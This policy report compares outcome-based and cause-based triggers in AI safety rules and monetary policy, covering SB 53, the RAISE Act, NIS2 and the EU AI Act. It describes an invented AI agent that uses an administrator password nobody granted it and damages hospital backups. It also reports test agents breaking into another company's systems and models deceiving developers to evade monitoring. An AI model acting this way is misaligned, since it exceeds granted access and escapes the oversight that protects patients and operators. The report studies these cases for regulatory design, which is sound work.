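# Outcome-based and cause-based triggers in AI safety rules

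## What a trigger contains and how it can treat causes

In AI safety laws and AI companies' safety policies, a trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that activates a duty to report an event, restrict or pause a system, or pay for damage. An outcome-based trigger fires on measured harm, such as a number of deaths or the length of an outage, whatever caused it. A cause-based trigger fires only when someone has traced the harm or danger to a specified source, such as an AI system, a listed kind of malfunction or a company's carelessness. The choice affects how early a regulator learns of a problem and how many of the reports it receives are worth acting on. Regulators of drugs, cars and computer networks have faced the same choice, and their rules set out the options more clearly than most AI statutes do.

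### The four parts

The indicator is the quantity or event that the trigger tracks. The threshold is the value of the indicator at which the trigger fires. The causal test, if there is one, is the required connection between an AI system and the harm. The response is the duty that applies once the trigger fires.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains all four. The US road-safety regulator addressed it to named makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or partial driver assistance. The indicator is crashes on public roads. A crash meets the threshold if it involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag going off, a pedestrian or cyclist being struck or, for systems that can do all the driving, a tow-away. The causal test is based on timing and requires the driving system to have been running at some point between thirty seconds before the crash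 and the end of the crash. The response is a report within five calendar days, and a company that fails to file risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 a day.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, divide a reporting duty into addressee, trigger, timeframe and consequence, and argue that nobody can enforce the duty in practice if any of these is missing. Their division is useful for finding gaps in a statute, but it is too coarse for the question of causes because it groups the indicator, threshold and causal test together as the trigger.

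The harm from a mistake differs a good deal among the three common responses. A needless report wastes some staff time. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the crash order, estimates two hours of work per report, or about 19,000 hours a year across some 110 companies. During a needless pause, users can't use the system and its maker loses revenue. A needless payment takes money from a party that did not owe it, usually after both sides have paid lawyers.

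### A scale of causal tests

The causal test comes in degrees. From weakest to strongest:

1. No link: the harm alone is enough.
2. Presence: an AI system was running at the time.
3. Contribution: the system played some part in producing the harm.
4. Necessity: the harm would not have happened without the system. Lawyers call this the but-for test.
5. Fault: someone responsible for the system was careless or broke a rule.
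6. Intent: someone meant the harm to happen.

The trigger in the EU's NIS2 directive on network security does not depend on an incident's cause. Under Article 23, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe operational disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. A flood in the server room can therefore qualify just as a break-in can. The organisation addresses the cause only in its report, where it must indicate, if applicable, whether it suspects unlawful or malicious acts, which shows that a legislator can collect information about intent without making intent part of the trigger.

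NHTSA's crash order mainly uses a presence test, but some provisions depend on whether the vehicle contributed to the crash. A car that touched nothing still counts as involved if its braking or steering contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's collision. For minor crashes, the order applies a stricter causal test, using a rough proxy for contribution. If an automated driving system was running and the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000, the company must report only if its vehicle was the only one in the crash or hit another one. NHTSA says it wanted to filter out many of the cases in which someone else ran into a stationary car.

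American drug regulation defines several degrees of causal connection. The federal rule on clinical trials of experimental drugs, eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, defines an adverse event as any untoward medical occurrence associated with the use of a drug, "whether or not considered drug related", so the drug only has to be present. The event is a suspected adverse reaction if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it, and an adverse reaction if the drug did cause it. The company running the trial must promptly report a suspected adverse reaction to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it is also serious and unexpected.

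These definitions draw a distinction that is missing from the six-step list, between the kind of causal link a rule requires and the strength of evidence required for it. A suspected adverse reaction and an adverse reaction involve the same link between drug and harm, and differ only in how sure one has to be of it. A drafter therefore has to choose both the link and the standard of proof, and a demanding link with a low standard can be easier to satisfy than a weak link with a high one. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) allows for different strengths of evidence by attaching confidence levels to the first question in its scheme for sorting AI incidents, whether AI was a causal factor at all.

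Fault and intent, at the top of the scale, also differ slightly in kind from the rest because they are judgements about conduct. A company can be careless without hurting anyone, or cause a death despite taking care. Fault sits above necessity here because a negligence claim requires both carelessness and causation. Gomez and colleagues leave intent out of their scheme because, they argue, responders can rarely determine it when they first sort incidents. They point to the World Health Organization's health regulations, which require countries to report certain outbreaks whether natural or deliberate.

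"Outcome-based" and "cause-based" describe regions of a scale that runs from rules with no causal test to rules that depend on fault. Rules that test for presence are harder to classify. The crash order is strictly cause-based, since an identical crash between two ordinary cars goes unreported. In practice it works much more like an outcome-based rule, because the vehicle's log is usually enough to establish presence and nobody has to explain why the crash happened. The difference between presence and contribution is larger, because a contribution test requires someone to give an explanation that someone else can dispute.

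### Whether harm must already have happened

The question of cause is separate from the question of whether the trigger can fire before anyone is harmed, though people often confuse the two. The answers can combine in any of four ways.

| | Harm must have occurred | Harm need not have occurred |
|---|---|---|
| **No cause required** | A hospital must report any outage that stops surgery. | A hospital must report any fault that could stop surgery, whatever its origin. |
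| **Cause required** | A developer must pay for an injury that its AI system caused. | A developer must pause an AI model that has deceived its safety testers. |

Calling a rule "precautionary" does not settle how it treats causes. Much of the debate about AI concerns rules that require either harm or a particular cause, but not both, so it is easy to assume that a rule that applies before harm occurs must specify a cause. But NIS2 requires neither, since it covers incidents merely capable of causing disruption, whatever their cause.

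In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) compare acting before harm occurs with acting after it. Acting before matters most when the harm is irreversible or arrives too fast for a remedy, as with an attack on critical infrastructure. But it requires predicting harms, and risks overbroad rules for a technology with so many uses. Waiting lets legislators learn from what actually goes wrong, but people get hurt in the meantime. Liability belongs partly to both approaches, because companies pay after harm occurs but the prospect of paying gives them a reason to prevent it. Gomez and colleagues add that a developer may observe its model helping someone with a weapon and never learn what that person did next. A trigger that requires confirmed harm may therefore leave the only witness with no duty to report what it saw.

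Schwab and colleagues sort outright bans along similar lines, by what they forbid. A capability prohibition forbids a system from being able to do something, even if nobody ever uses it that way. A use prohibition forbids a particular application, however weak or powerful the system. An outcome prohibition forbids a named harmful result, however the system was designed and whatever anyone intended. Officials can enforce a capability ban by testing a model before release. Enforcing a use ban requires policing conduct, and enforcing an outcome ban requires incident reports and liability. The researchers mapped 127 prohibitions across nineteen countries and the European Union, of which 90 concern uses, 24 capabilities and 13 outcomes.

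They conclude that enforcement mostly "waits on harm". This is slightly too strong for bans on use, and elsewhere in the paper they say more carefully that authorities can act once misconduct has occurred, even if nobody has suffered from it yet. An outcome prohibition is also different from an outcome-based trigger. A statute that forbids AI systems to produce some result disregards intent but still requires that an AI system be involved, which puts it at presence or above on the scale. A rule's parts are more informative than its label. For the same risk, loss of control over an AI system, Schwab and colleagues found limits on self-replication in New South Wales, human approval for critical actions in India's guidelines, and a commitment not to proceed in the EU's code of practice. No two of these share a threshold or a trigger.

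### One outage under four rules

An invented case shows why these choices matter. A hospital group uses an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to tidy up server settings overnight. At 1:40 a.m. the agent logs in with an administrator's password that nobody gave it. At 2:10 the patient-record system goes down, and the emergency department starts turning ambulances away. Technicians restore the system at 9:10. Six weeks later, investigators conclude that a worn-out disk controller would have failed at 2:10 in any case. Without the agent, though, the technicians would have restored the system within an hour. The agent had kept restarting the servers, which ruined the backup and extended the outage to seven hours.

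The first example is an outage rule that requires the hospital to report any loss of patient records lasting longer than an hour, whatever the reason. The rule fires at 3:10 a.m., and staff need only a clock to apply it. It is a simplified version of the NIS2 duty, for which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, shows steps at 24 hours, 72 hours and one month.

Under a presence rule, the agent's developer must report any such outage if the agent was active on the network during the outage or in the half hour before it. This condition is also met at 3:10, although the developer may not find out until someone at the hospital reads the logs.

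A liability rule, under which the developer pays for harm that would not have happened without its agent, cannot be applied until week six at the earliest. Even then, what the developer owes depends on how one describes the harm. The developer owes nothing if the harm is "an outage", since the disk was going to fail regardless, but owes for six of the seven hours if the harm is the length of the outage.

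Finally, suppose the hospital must pause any agent that uses access nobody granted it. This permission rule fires at 1:40, half an hour before anything breaks, and pausing the agent then would save the backup. But the rule depends on a person or software checking logins in the middle of the night.

If criminals instead bring the system down with ransomware while the agent works harmlessly, the outage rule and the presence rule still fire, but the other two do not. The presence rule's report is a false alarm if the purpose was to learn about misbehaving agents. If the agent uses the stolen password but the disk keeps working, the event is a near miss, meaning that it could have done serious harm but did not. Only the permission rule reports it.

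### Reasons to ignore the cause and reasons to ask

Ignoring causes allows faster reporting. NHTSA lets an unverified allegation of a crash trigger the reporting deadline because it wants reports while the evidence is fresh, and it turned down requests for independent verification partly because of the delay. Leaving causes out also keeps disputes over blame out of the decision to report, when a company has the most reason to raise them. NHTSA says it made its definition of a crash broad and objective so that companies would make fewer subjective judgements about what qualifies. A cause-neutral rule also applies without anyone having to explain the failure. A list of known malfunctions covers only those its drafters thought of, which is a real weakness with a technology whose failures keep surprising its makers. When Gomez and colleagues applied their own scheme to ten incidents, they classified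 an alleged ricin plot as "discard" because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The exercise covered only ten cases and relied on a good deal of judgement, so it doesn't show how often this would happen, but an authority would probably want to hear about a poison plot in which AI may have played a role.

One reason to ask about causes is that a trigger should pick out the problem it exists to address. *New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (2011), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describes how too many single case reports that nobody could interpret distracted the FDA and trial investigators from genuine safety problems. The revised rule came with guidance on assessing causality. Asking about causes is also fairer when the response is more than paperwork, since few people would think it right to charge the agent's developer for the hour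 of outage that the disk would have caused anyway. Causes also help show what to fix, because an engineer cannot tell from a count of outages whether to replace a disk or restrict an agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that causal analysis of agent incidents needs activity logs, system details and information about the agent's tools, none of which the public incident databases contain.

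People can learn from an incident even if its cause is not known at first. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the European Commission's reporting form initially has only brief questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definitive root causes to the final report. The frameworks from the OECD and from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, collect detailed causal information from the start. How much to ask for early on remains an open question. The drug-trial rule makes early questions easier to answer because, under the eCFR's text, a company that files a report does not admit by filing it that its drug caused the event.

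The FDA moved towards causal assessment, while NHTSA kept a test that can be settled by checking a log. The most likely explanation is the baseline, the level of harm to expect when nothing unusual is happening. People in drug trials are often ill already, and many would have had heart attacks or infections without the drug, so the regulator can learn little from a single event. The FDA's rule therefore has companies compare how often such events occur in the treated group and in a control group. A crash with the driving system running, by contrast, is a discrete event that an investigator can examine. Among AI harms, distress in chatbot users resembles the drug trial, since many of them would have been distressed anyway, while an agent using a stolen password on a hospital server is closer to the crash.

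## How monetary policy can respond to total spending without identifying the shock

Central banks face a similar choice when prices start rising quickly. They can raise interest rates at once, or first work out why prices are rising, which takes time and often goes wrong. Since the late 1970s, some economists have argued for a rule that wouldn't require the bank to identify the cause. The bank would watch nominal GDP, the total amount of money spent on a country's output, and keep it growing at a steady rate. This rule is at the outcome-based end of the scale because it has an indicator, a threshold and a response but no causal test.

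### Demand shocks and supply shocks

A central bank influences the economy mainly through interest rates. When it cuts them (loosening policy), borrowing gets cheaper, people and firms spend more, and output and prices both tend to rise. Raising them (tightening policy) tends to lower both. The bank has no instrument that raises output while lowering prices.

A demand shock is an unexpected change in how much people want to spend. In a banking panic, for instance, households save more, shops sell less, and firms cut production and hold back price rises. Output growth and inflation fall together, and the central bank can counter the fall by loosening monetary policy.

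A supply shock is an unexpected change in how much the economy can produce. If an embargo cuts off oil imports, factories make less and charge more. The central bank cannot supply the missing oil, and tightening monetary policy to hold prices down would reduce output even further. In *Facts, Fears, and Functionality of NGDP Level Targeting*, the economist David Beckworth (2019) concludes that central banks should ignore price changes that reflect the economy's productive capacity and respond to those that come from demand.

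To follow this advice, a central bank with an inflation target has to tell supply shocks from demand shocks, and Beckworth thinks officials are unlikely to manage it in real time. Between April and October 2008, the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) decided against further loosening because commodity prices were pushing up inflation, even though the economy was slowing. Sumner (2014), in *Nominal GDP Targeting*, describes the meeting just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, when the Fed left its rate at 2% and cited equal risks of inflation and recession. Bond prices that day implied inflation of only 1.23% a year over the next five years. Beckworth and Sumner both campaign for nominal GDP targeting, and the economy had many other problems in 2008. Still, even with its many economists, the Fed was reacting to an inflation figure that gave it little information about demand.

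### A 5% target step by step

Growth in total spending is roughly real growth (the increase in the quantity of goods and services) plus inflation (the increase in their prices). If an economy grows by 3% a year in the long run, a central bank that wants 2% inflation aims for 5% spending growth. Sumner uses the same figures. The two bad years in this table are invented.

| | Real growth | Inflation | Growth in spending | Response under a 5% spending target | Response under a 2% inflation target |
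|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal year** | 3% | 2% | 5% | None | None |
| **Demand falls** | 0% | 1% | 1% | Loosen | Loosen |
| **Supply falls** | −1% | 6% | 5% | None | Tighten, unless the bank identifies a supply shock |

When demand falls, spending grows four points slower than the central bank's 5% target, so the bank loosens policy. An inflation target leads to the same response, since inflation is also below target. When supply falls, real growth drops by four points and inflation rises by four points. The two changes cancel out, so spending still grows by 5% and the bank does nothing.

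Under an inflation target, the bank would first have to ask what caused the 6% inflation. If it didn't, it might raise interest rates sharply. The Taylor rule, a well-known formula for setting interest rates, shows by how much. *Beyond the Taylor Rule* (Nakamura, Riblier and Steinsson, 2025) reproduces a version in which the rate equals 2, plus inflation, plus half the excess of inflation over 2%, plus half the percentage gap between actual and sustainable output. With no output gap, inflation of 2% implies an interest rate of 4%, and inflation of 6% implies 10%. A rise of that size would cut spending in an economy already short of oil. In a post for Econlib, Sumner (2014) argues more generally that an inflation target forces a central bank to respond to a bad supply shock by reducing demand as well.

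Shocks often overlap. Suppose an embargo and a banking panic hit together, leaving real growth at −3% and inflation at 4%. An inflation target suggests tightening. But total spending has grown by only 1%, so a spending target requires loosening, and the central bank doesn't have to work out how much of the damage each shock did.

A central bank that "does nothing" doesn't try to change the growth of spending, but it may still have to move interest rates to keep spending steady. Sumner's example is a slowdown in population growth. This is a supply shock, but it also lowers the interest rate that keeps spending steady, so a bank that left its rate unchanged would let spending fall.

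A central bank that targets total spending doesn't have to identify each shock, because this indicator separates the shocks the bank can offset from those it can't. A demand shock changes total spending, and the bank can reverse the change. A supply shock mainly changes how that spending divides between output and prices, which the bank has no good way to alter. Economists did the causal analysis once, when they chose the indicator, so officials don't have to repeat it at every meeting.

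Not every outcome-based rule can safely ignore causes. An inflation target is also outcome-based if a bank applies it mechanically, but it produces the wrong response to an oil embargo. In the Macro Market Musings blog post *Supply Shocks and Nominal GDP Targeting* (2011), Beckworth calls inflation a symptom that either a supply shock or a demand shock can produce. According to Brookings' *Central banks must target growth not inflation*, inflation targets worked well in rich countries during two decades in which demand shocks were important. An indicator that cannot distinguish between kinds of shock may seem to work for years if most of the shocks are of one kind.

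### How the rule might have performed

No central bank has adopted a nominal GDP level target, as Sumner concedes in the Mercatus Center's *An Effective Monetary Policy with Nominal GDP Level Targeting*. The closest real case may be Israel, whose central bank officially targets inflation of 1 to 3%. Beckworth shows that total spending there stayed close to a steady path from 2008 to 2018, while inflation briefly topped 5% in 2009 and averaged 1.9%. Because Israel is one small economy whose central bank had not committed to the rule, most of the evidence has to come from simulations.

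Hall and Mankiw (1994), in *Nominal Income Targeting*, estimated how the US economy would have fared from 1972 to 1991 if the Fed had kept forecasts of nominal income on target. Nominal income equals total spending, or nominal GDP, because every dollar someone spends is a dollar someone else earns. One equation in their model determines inflation from past inflation, the output gap and random price shocks, and the other is the rule that keeps forecast nominal income on target. They used the price shocks and forecasting errors of the period and set average spending growth at 2.5% a year. With their settings, after a year, about three-quarters of a change in spending shows up in output and the remaining quarter in prices.

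Three versions of a total-spending rule set different targets. Under a growth target, the central bank aims for the same growth rate every year and doesn't make up for past misses. Under a level target, it aims to keep spending on a fixed path, so it has to make up for a miss. In an example with a 4% target from *The Fed's 2024–25 Framework Review* (Beckworth 2024), spending shrinks by 1% one year, so the bank has to aim for 9.25% growth the next year to return to the path. Under a hybrid target, the bank raises its growth target when real output is below its sustainable level and lowers it when output is above that level.

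The table gives Hall and Mankiw's results for targets set four quarters ahead. The figures are standard deviations in per cent, so lower numbers mean a steadier economy.

| | Price level | Inflation | Output gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual policy | 34.09 | 2.51 | 2.49 |
| Growth target | 4.43 | 3.26 | 5.15 |
| Level target | 1.92 | 2.14 | 3.20 |
| Hybrid target | 2.34 | 1.74 | 2.26 |
| Growth or level target, no forecast errors | 1.82 | 1.89 | 1.72 |
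| Hybrid target, no forecast errors | 1.86 | 1.62 | 1.12 |

Kenneth West pointed out, in a comment published with the paper, that the very large improvement in the price level holds essentially by assumption. Limiting average spending growth to 2.5% rules out the chronic inflation of the actual period, which averaged almost 6% a year. The results for output are more informative and less favorable. A growth target doubles the volatility of the output gap, and a level target also increases it. The hybrid target is the only one that improves on actual policy, and the improvement is small.

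The hybrid is also the only version that treats a shortfall in output differently from a rise in prices, so the bank has to estimate how much the economy can sustainably produce. That estimate is a large part of the diagnosis the simpler versions avoid. West added that the simulation runs the hybrid rule on final, revised output figures, which the Fed would not have had at the time.

Forecasting errors account for much of the output gap's volatility under a growth target. Without them, its standard deviation drops from 5.15 to 1.72. Hall and Mankiw expect the true figure to lie between these two, because erratic Fed policy caused some of the errors. In early 1982, for example, nominal income was 6.5% below the forecast made a year earlier, partly because policy had been unexpectedly tight. A Fed committed to a rule would not have caused that surprise. Setting targets further ahead, at eight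 quarters, also lowered the standard deviation, to 2.58 under the growth target and 1.90 under the hybrid.

### Objections and replies

Svensson (2020), in *Monetary Policy Strategies for the Federal Reserve*, objects that the rule treats output and prices as perfect substitutes. He writes the loss that a central bank tries to minimise as

L = [(p − p*) + (y − y*)]²

where p and y are the logarithms of the price level and real output, and stars mark their desired values. If prices are 3% too high and output is 3% too low, the loss is zero, although few people would call that a good year. Under the alternative he compares it with, flexible price-level targeting, the loss is (p − p*)² + ¼(y − y*)², which comes to 11.25 in the same situation.

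Selgin (2024), in *A Critique of Lars Svensson's Arguments Against NGDP Targeting*, argues that if a supply shock cuts output by 3%, sustainable output has fallen too, so there is no gap between them. This seems right for an oil embargo, but it doesn't cover a shock that raises prices without changing capacity. Hall and Mankiw's model includes such shocks. As they describe it, a nominal income target makes output fall by 1% for each 1% by which prices are too high.

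Selgin has a better reply, which he credits to the economist Nick Rowe. Even if the economy reached the bad outcome Svensson describes, the bank could only loosen, raising both output and prices, or tighten, lowering both. Knowing the cause would not give it another instrument. The remaining dispute is about weights, because a bank may not want to trade output against prices one for one. Hall and Mankiw accept that a rule with more weight on output would do better, while Svensson's formula puts more weight on prices, so rejecting equal weights doesn't settle which should get more.

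Another problem is that the US publishes nominal GDP quarterly and revises the figures for years. Svensson adds that the bank would have to revise its target path for the past as well as the future, and would struggle to explain this to the public. Beckworth answers that the Taylor rule requires even more information, because officials need to know both real output and sustainable output. Nakamura and colleagues partly support this. They find that the Taylor rule, applied to the data officials had at the time, closely matches Fed policy from 1966 to 1979, a period many economists regard as a disaster. The main error was overestimating how much the economy could produce. Sumner's Mercatus Center paper suggests averaging nominal GDP with a separate estimate of total income, since the two should be equal and the average appears to be more accurate than either.

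Policy also takes many months to affect spending. Hall and Mankiw compare the central bank to a novice steering a large ship, who turns the wheel too far and then overcorrects. They propose that the bank adjust policy until private forecasters expect spending to be on target in a year or two. Forecasts respond within days. Between 1971 and 1992, the consensus forecast explained 38% of the variation in spending growth over the following year, with a typical error of about 2.3 percentage points. Targeting the forecast solves much of the delay problem, but it weakens the claim that nobody needs a diagnosis. Forecasters will ask what is driving spending in order to predict it, so some of the causal analysis moves from the rule to the forecast.

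The cause of a shock eventually matters if it permanently changes the economy's growth rate. If long-run real growth drops from 3% to 1%, a 5% spending target eventually means 4% inflation rather than 2%. Beckworth reports that Jeffrey Frankel would reset the target every three to five years, whereas Selgin would let average inflation drift. Beckworth calculates that a 5% target in the United States since 1960 would have implied trend inflation averaging 1.96%, with a low of 0.25% in 1967 and a high of 4% in 2010. That range is tolerable, but resetting the target requires someone to judge whether a supply shock is permanent, which can take years.

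Results also depend on the model. Hall and Mankiw recount that Charles Bean, in an early paper, favoured nominal income targeting under certain assumptions about the labour market, and that West then showed the conclusions to be specific to Bean's model. Sumner responds by relying less on models. He points out that most wage and debt contracts specify amounts of money, so when total money income falls, firms lay off workers and borrowers default. This is a reason to stabilise spending, but it can't show how well a particular version of the rule would perform.

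Perhaps the most serious challenge to this approach is the Fed's attempt to diagnose the cause of inflation after the Covid pandemic. The Fed partly ignored a rise in inflation that it attributed to supply, and inflation later came down without a recession. In early 2022, when the gap was widest, its interest rate was more than 11 percentage points below the one the Taylor rule prescribed. Nakamura and colleagues find that central banks with a long record of low inflation could do this safely, while less trusted ones had to raise rates more and still ended up with more inflation. They also caution that a central bank loses some trust with each attempt, because it has a short-run incentive to avoid tightening and the public can rarely check its diagnosis at the time.

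Beckworth reads the same episode differently. By mid-2021, forecasts showed total spending rising above its pre-pandemic trend by the end of the year, so a central bank following a forward-looking version of his rule would probably have started tightening that spring or summer. No one can know whether this would have been better, but under the rule the Fed would not have had to persuade anyone that the shock came from supply.

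### When a rule can leave out the diagnosis

The case for the spending target and the objections to it yield six conditions.

1. The parts of the indicator add up in one unit. Output and prices both contribute to a sum of money, so a fall in one can cancel a rise in the other. Even so, economists dispute whether the two should count equally.
2. Someone measures the indicator often and knows roughly how large the errors are. In Hall and Mankiw's simulations, forecasting errors make the difference between a rule that steadies output and one that destabilises it.
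3. Mistakes are reversible. If spending grows too fast one year, the bank can slow it the next, although people who lose their jobs in a recession do not get the year back.
4. The instrument moves the indicator whatever the cause. Higher interest rates reduce spending whether easy credit or strong exports pushed it up. This condition came under strain in December 2008, when the Fed's rate was close to zero and could fall no further.
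5. The right response depends on the indicator and not on the cause. If spending grows by 5%, the bank should leave it alone, whether inflation is 2% or 6%. The disputes about weights and long-run growth are really about how closely this holds.
6. The people whose conduct the rule measures or constrains cannot easily distort the measure. Few firms are big enough to shift a national total. Hall and Mankiw want outside forecasters to supply the forecast because the Fed has incentives of its own.

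A central bank can respond to total spending without identifying the shock because its instrument affects spending of any origin and the right response is the same for each origin. Inflation is at least as easy to measure as nominal GDP, but the right response to a given rate can depend on the cause. If inflation is 6%, the central bank should tighten after a spending boom but be patient after an oil embargo. A common unit, good measurement, reversible mistakes and honestly reported figures also help, but they would help almost any rule, including one with a causal test.

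These economists were writing about monetary policy, and the comparison with AI triggers is this report's own. In the hospital example, a cause-neutral trigger works well if the response to an outage is a report, because the regulator wants to know about a long outage whether a failed disk, a criminal or an AI agent caused it. The same trigger works badly if the response is to pause the agent, because when ransomware caused the outage, pausing the harmless agent would not restore access to the records.

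A central bank can use nominal GDP to set interest rates, but a regulator cannot use hours of outage in the same way to decide on an AI pause. That would require a measure that rises when AI systems do harm that a pause would reduce, and stays level when the harm comes from elsewhere. Counts of deaths or hours of lost service include both kinds of harm. Deaths and lost hours also have no common unit, some of the harm is permanent, and companies often supply the figures themselves.

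## What AI incident laws require before a report is due

A report is less of a burden than a pause or a payment, so it is the easiest of the three to require without a causal test. Yet California, New York and Illinois require a report only if an AI model was involved in one of four specified ways, and three of the four also require that someone has already suffered harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in to them.

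### The four categories in California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those who train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, lists four kinds:

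1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm results from the materialisation of a "catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

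A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere doesn't count.

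The second category therefore combines a very high threshold with a contribution test and a list of qualifying causes. The word "foreseeable" is odd in a reporting rule, since a state would presumably learn most from disasters nobody foresaw. The phrase "single incident" also excludes ongoing conditions, such as distress spread over thousands of chatbot users.

The thresholds fit together awkwardly. If an agent escapes its developer's control and a technician breaks a wrist as a result, the developer must report it under the third category. If the escaped agent instead destroys $900 million worth of data, none of the first three categories applies.

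The fourth category requires no harm. It is also the only category that excludes evaluations, and it excludes only those designed to elicit deception. If an agent got out of control during a hacking test and injured someone, its developer would have to report it. Press accounts often overstate these conditions. For example, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that developers must disclose only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

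### How the harm requirement got in

Earlier versions of the bill had a wider trigger. The table compares the enacted text with the version described in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July 2025.

| | July 2025 version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| **Access to weights** | Any unauthorised access, alteration or copying | Only if death or bodily injury results |
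| **Loss of control** | Causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Causes death or bodily injury |
| **Deception** | Outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| **Catastrophic risk** | More than 100 people or $1 billion, from one incident, scheme or course of conduct | More than 50 people or $1 billion, from one incident |

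By 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had attributed a list of changes to opponents' concerns, including narrowing some incident categories "to those that actually result in harm". Legislators also halved the number of casualties needed for a catastrophe, which broadened the definition. But they removed weight theft without injury and loss of control with purely financial damage, the two events a developer is most likely to know about before the public does.

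The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected to the reporting duty, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor vote. They argue that a company may not know all the facts within the 15 days it has to report. The statute partly addresses this concern by letting developers amend a report later. The objection is stronger against the narrow trigger than it would be against a wide one, because a company can usually tell within 15 days that someone has copied its weights but may take much longer to find out whether anyone was hurt as a result.

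New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. According to Mondaq, the version first passed required a report on any event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as the model acting on its own without a user's request, or unauthorised access to its weights. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced this with California's four categories in almost identical words. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* uses the same definition.

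In California and New York, the final negotiations added a requirement of harm and kept the requirement of an AI cause. The earlier texts covered dangerous behaviour by a model even if it hurt nobody, but the enacted laws usually require a developer to report only if the model misbehaved and someone got hurt.

### When the clock starts

The three states differ mainly in their deadlines. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident". New York allows 72 hours, and under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) that period begins when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has. The New York rule, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, combines California's causal test with an explicitly lower standard of proof. A California developer could argue that it has not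 discovered a critical safety incident until it has confirmed every element, whereas a New York developer's 72 hours would begin once it had enough facts for a reasonable belief.

Illinois also allows 72 hours to report an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists incident reports among the duties that begin in January 2028, but Carahsoft, a software distributor, says incident reporting begins in January 2027. Illinois and New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million.

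All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An imminent risk alone doesn't trigger the shorter deadline, because the event must already qualify as a critical safety incident. When the agent in the hospital example logs in with a password nobody gave it, it endangers patients but hasn't injured any. Unless it has also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes, no critical safety incident has occurred and the 24-hour deadline doesn't apply.

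### Wider harms in Europe, earlier warnings in Congress

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the models that the American laws cover. Both duties start from the definition of a "serious incident" in Article 3(49).

According to the law firm Freshfields, a serious incident under Article 73 of the EU AI Act is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four outcomes. Agent Liability EU lists these as death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights obligations under EU law, and serious damage to property or the environment. The Act requires the disruption of infrastructure to be irreversible as well as serious, so a seven-hour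 hospital outage probably would not qualify unless a patient suffered serious harm.

This trigger still requires harm and an AI cause, but both are easier to satisfy than in California. The AI's contribution can be indirect, and one serious injury or harm to someone's rights is enough. Article 73 also has a low standard of proof, since a provider must report once it has established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or ten days for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure.

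Article 55 is vaguer, requiring providers to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025) explain the duty in Article 73 but do not cover Article 55. For general-purpose models, the Commission has instead issued a reporting template, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates to 4 November 2025. Filing the template is not an admission of wrongdoing.

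Companies can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. Measure 9.3 of the Code gives them two days to report disrupted infrastructure, ten to report a death, and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It also gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights, though cybersecurity breaches are not among the four outcomes in the Act.

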